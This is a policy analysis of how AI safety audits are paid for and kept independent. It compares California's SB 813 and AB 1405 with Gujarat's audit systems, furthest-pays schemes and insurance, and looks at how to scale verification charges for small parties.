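Under most current plans for AI audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in Illinois's yearly audits. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several plans that use independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire one of these organizations. Connecticut has created a pilot programme that can approve up to five of them, and Virginia is studying the idea.

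The governor approved California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, although AI Frontiers writes that the bill failed this session. The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and a state agency then has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. The version AI Frontiers described would have shielded approved developers from some lawsuits. Under the enacted law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

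The governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. According to a legislative summary on CalMatters, the bill bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if they have an interest that would probably impair their objectivity. The state can remove auditors from the registry for breaking these rules.

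The table compares SB 813 with the two systems in Gujarat and with a furthest-pays scheme that uses a central fund.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | SB 813 | Furthest-pays with a central fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the verifier | Plant | Random draw | Developer, if it wants one | Random draw |
| Who advances the money | Plant | Central fund | Usually the developer | Central fund, from deposits |
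| Who finally bears the cost | Plant | Central fund | Usually the developer | Party furthest from the verifier's figure |
| Who sets the fee | Plant and auditor | Organisers, in advance | The parties, at "reasonable market rates" | Fund, in advance |

SB 813 is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment. It adds some safeguards, such as yearly disclosure of funding changes that bear on a verifier's independence. But its ban on pay that depends on the findings doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please a client in order to be hired again, and in Gujarat the threat of decertification didn't remove it either. The comparison isn't exact, because AI auditors will be fewer and better known than Gujarat's, and may have more to lose from a public mistake.

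A central fund might also avoid the legal conflict between the furthest-pays rule and bans of this kind. SB 813 restricts the terms a verifier may accept, so a verifier paid a flat fee by a fund would comply even if the fund later charged the less accurate party. Illinois also restricts the developer's payments, so its law might need an exception.

AI Frontiers proposes replacing developer-paid verifiers with compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting harm. This could work well for judging how dangerous a model is. It would do less to encourage honest reporting of compute, since an insurer loses nothing when a developer understates its compute and no accident follows.

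Evaluators who work inside a company for long periods depend on it for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. A company could give a friendly evaluator more access than a critical one even if a central fund paid both. An agreement with embedded evaluators should therefore fix both the fee and the terms of access.

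Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would be a natural choice to run the random draws and repeat checks, though experience in Gujarat suggests that the power to punish auditors achieves little unless someone regularly repeats their measurements.

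Developers also sponsor some of the organisations that test their models. ARC Prize accepted donations from five AI laboratories to help build ARC-AGI-3. It promises that donations don't affect its testing or scores, and has recruited academics to audit its methods. Each of the five donors has less influence than a single sponsor would, and hidden questions make it harder to favour one model unnoticed. The donors could still share an interest in decisions that affect every score, such as what a harness lets models remember. A review of those decisions by an outside panel before testing began would be more reassuring than a promise about individual scores.

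### When one party can afford to lose

Even with a neutral verifier, the same bill can ruin one party and barely affect another. The figures below are invented and use the $1 million bill from the compute example.

| Party | Yearly revenue or budget | $1 million as a share | Charge at 0.1% of revenue or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | $2 million | 50% | $2,000 |
| Small developer | $20 million | 5% | $20,000 |
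| Large laboratory | $20 billion | 0.005% | $20 million |

The large laboratory earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The university group would have to risk half its yearly budget to report a figure that the laboratory disputes, so it may keep quiet even if it is probably right. The group may also have less accurate instruments, and would then pay more often than the laboratory even if both were honest.

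Charging each party 0.1% of its revenue or budget, as in the last column, would make the risk more equal. It would also weaken the deterrent for small developers, because what a developer gains by misreporting doesn't necessarily depend on its size. In the compute example, a report just under the EU threshold was worthwhile if the duties cost more than about $270,000. A $20,000 charge instead of the $1 million bill would lower that figure to about $5,400.

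Unequal charges also affect how much each side exaggerates. Suppose the buyer in the shipment example is small and pays only $200 if its figure is furthest off, while the seller still pays $2,000. Under the middle-figure rule, the buyer would exaggerate by about 6.8 units instead of 3.3, and the seller by about 3.6. The average settled figure would fall by only about 0.2 units, because the verifier's figure is usually the middle one. But the buyer's reports would be much less useful when nobody checked them.

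Scaling also creates practical problems. When the university group loses, its $2,000 leaves $998,000 of the bill for someone else to pay. The large laboratory pays $19 million more than the verification cost if it loses, and that excess is a fine, which would probably need separate legal authority. Revenue can also be a poor measure of wealth. A new company might have almost no revenue but billions of dollars from investors, and a large company could report through a small subsidiary unless the rule counted the whole group's revenue.

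A cap for small parties seems better than scaling the charge for everyone. The university group might pay at most $2,000, with a public fund covering the rest, unless its figure differed from the verifier's by more than honest error would explain. If the limit were two standard deviations of the usual honest difference, an honest group would lose the cap only about 5% of the time, while a group that misreported by a large amount could still owe the full bill. The fund would also have to advance the group's deposit, because a group that can't find $1 million before the test can't use the procedure, even if it would get the money back afterwards.
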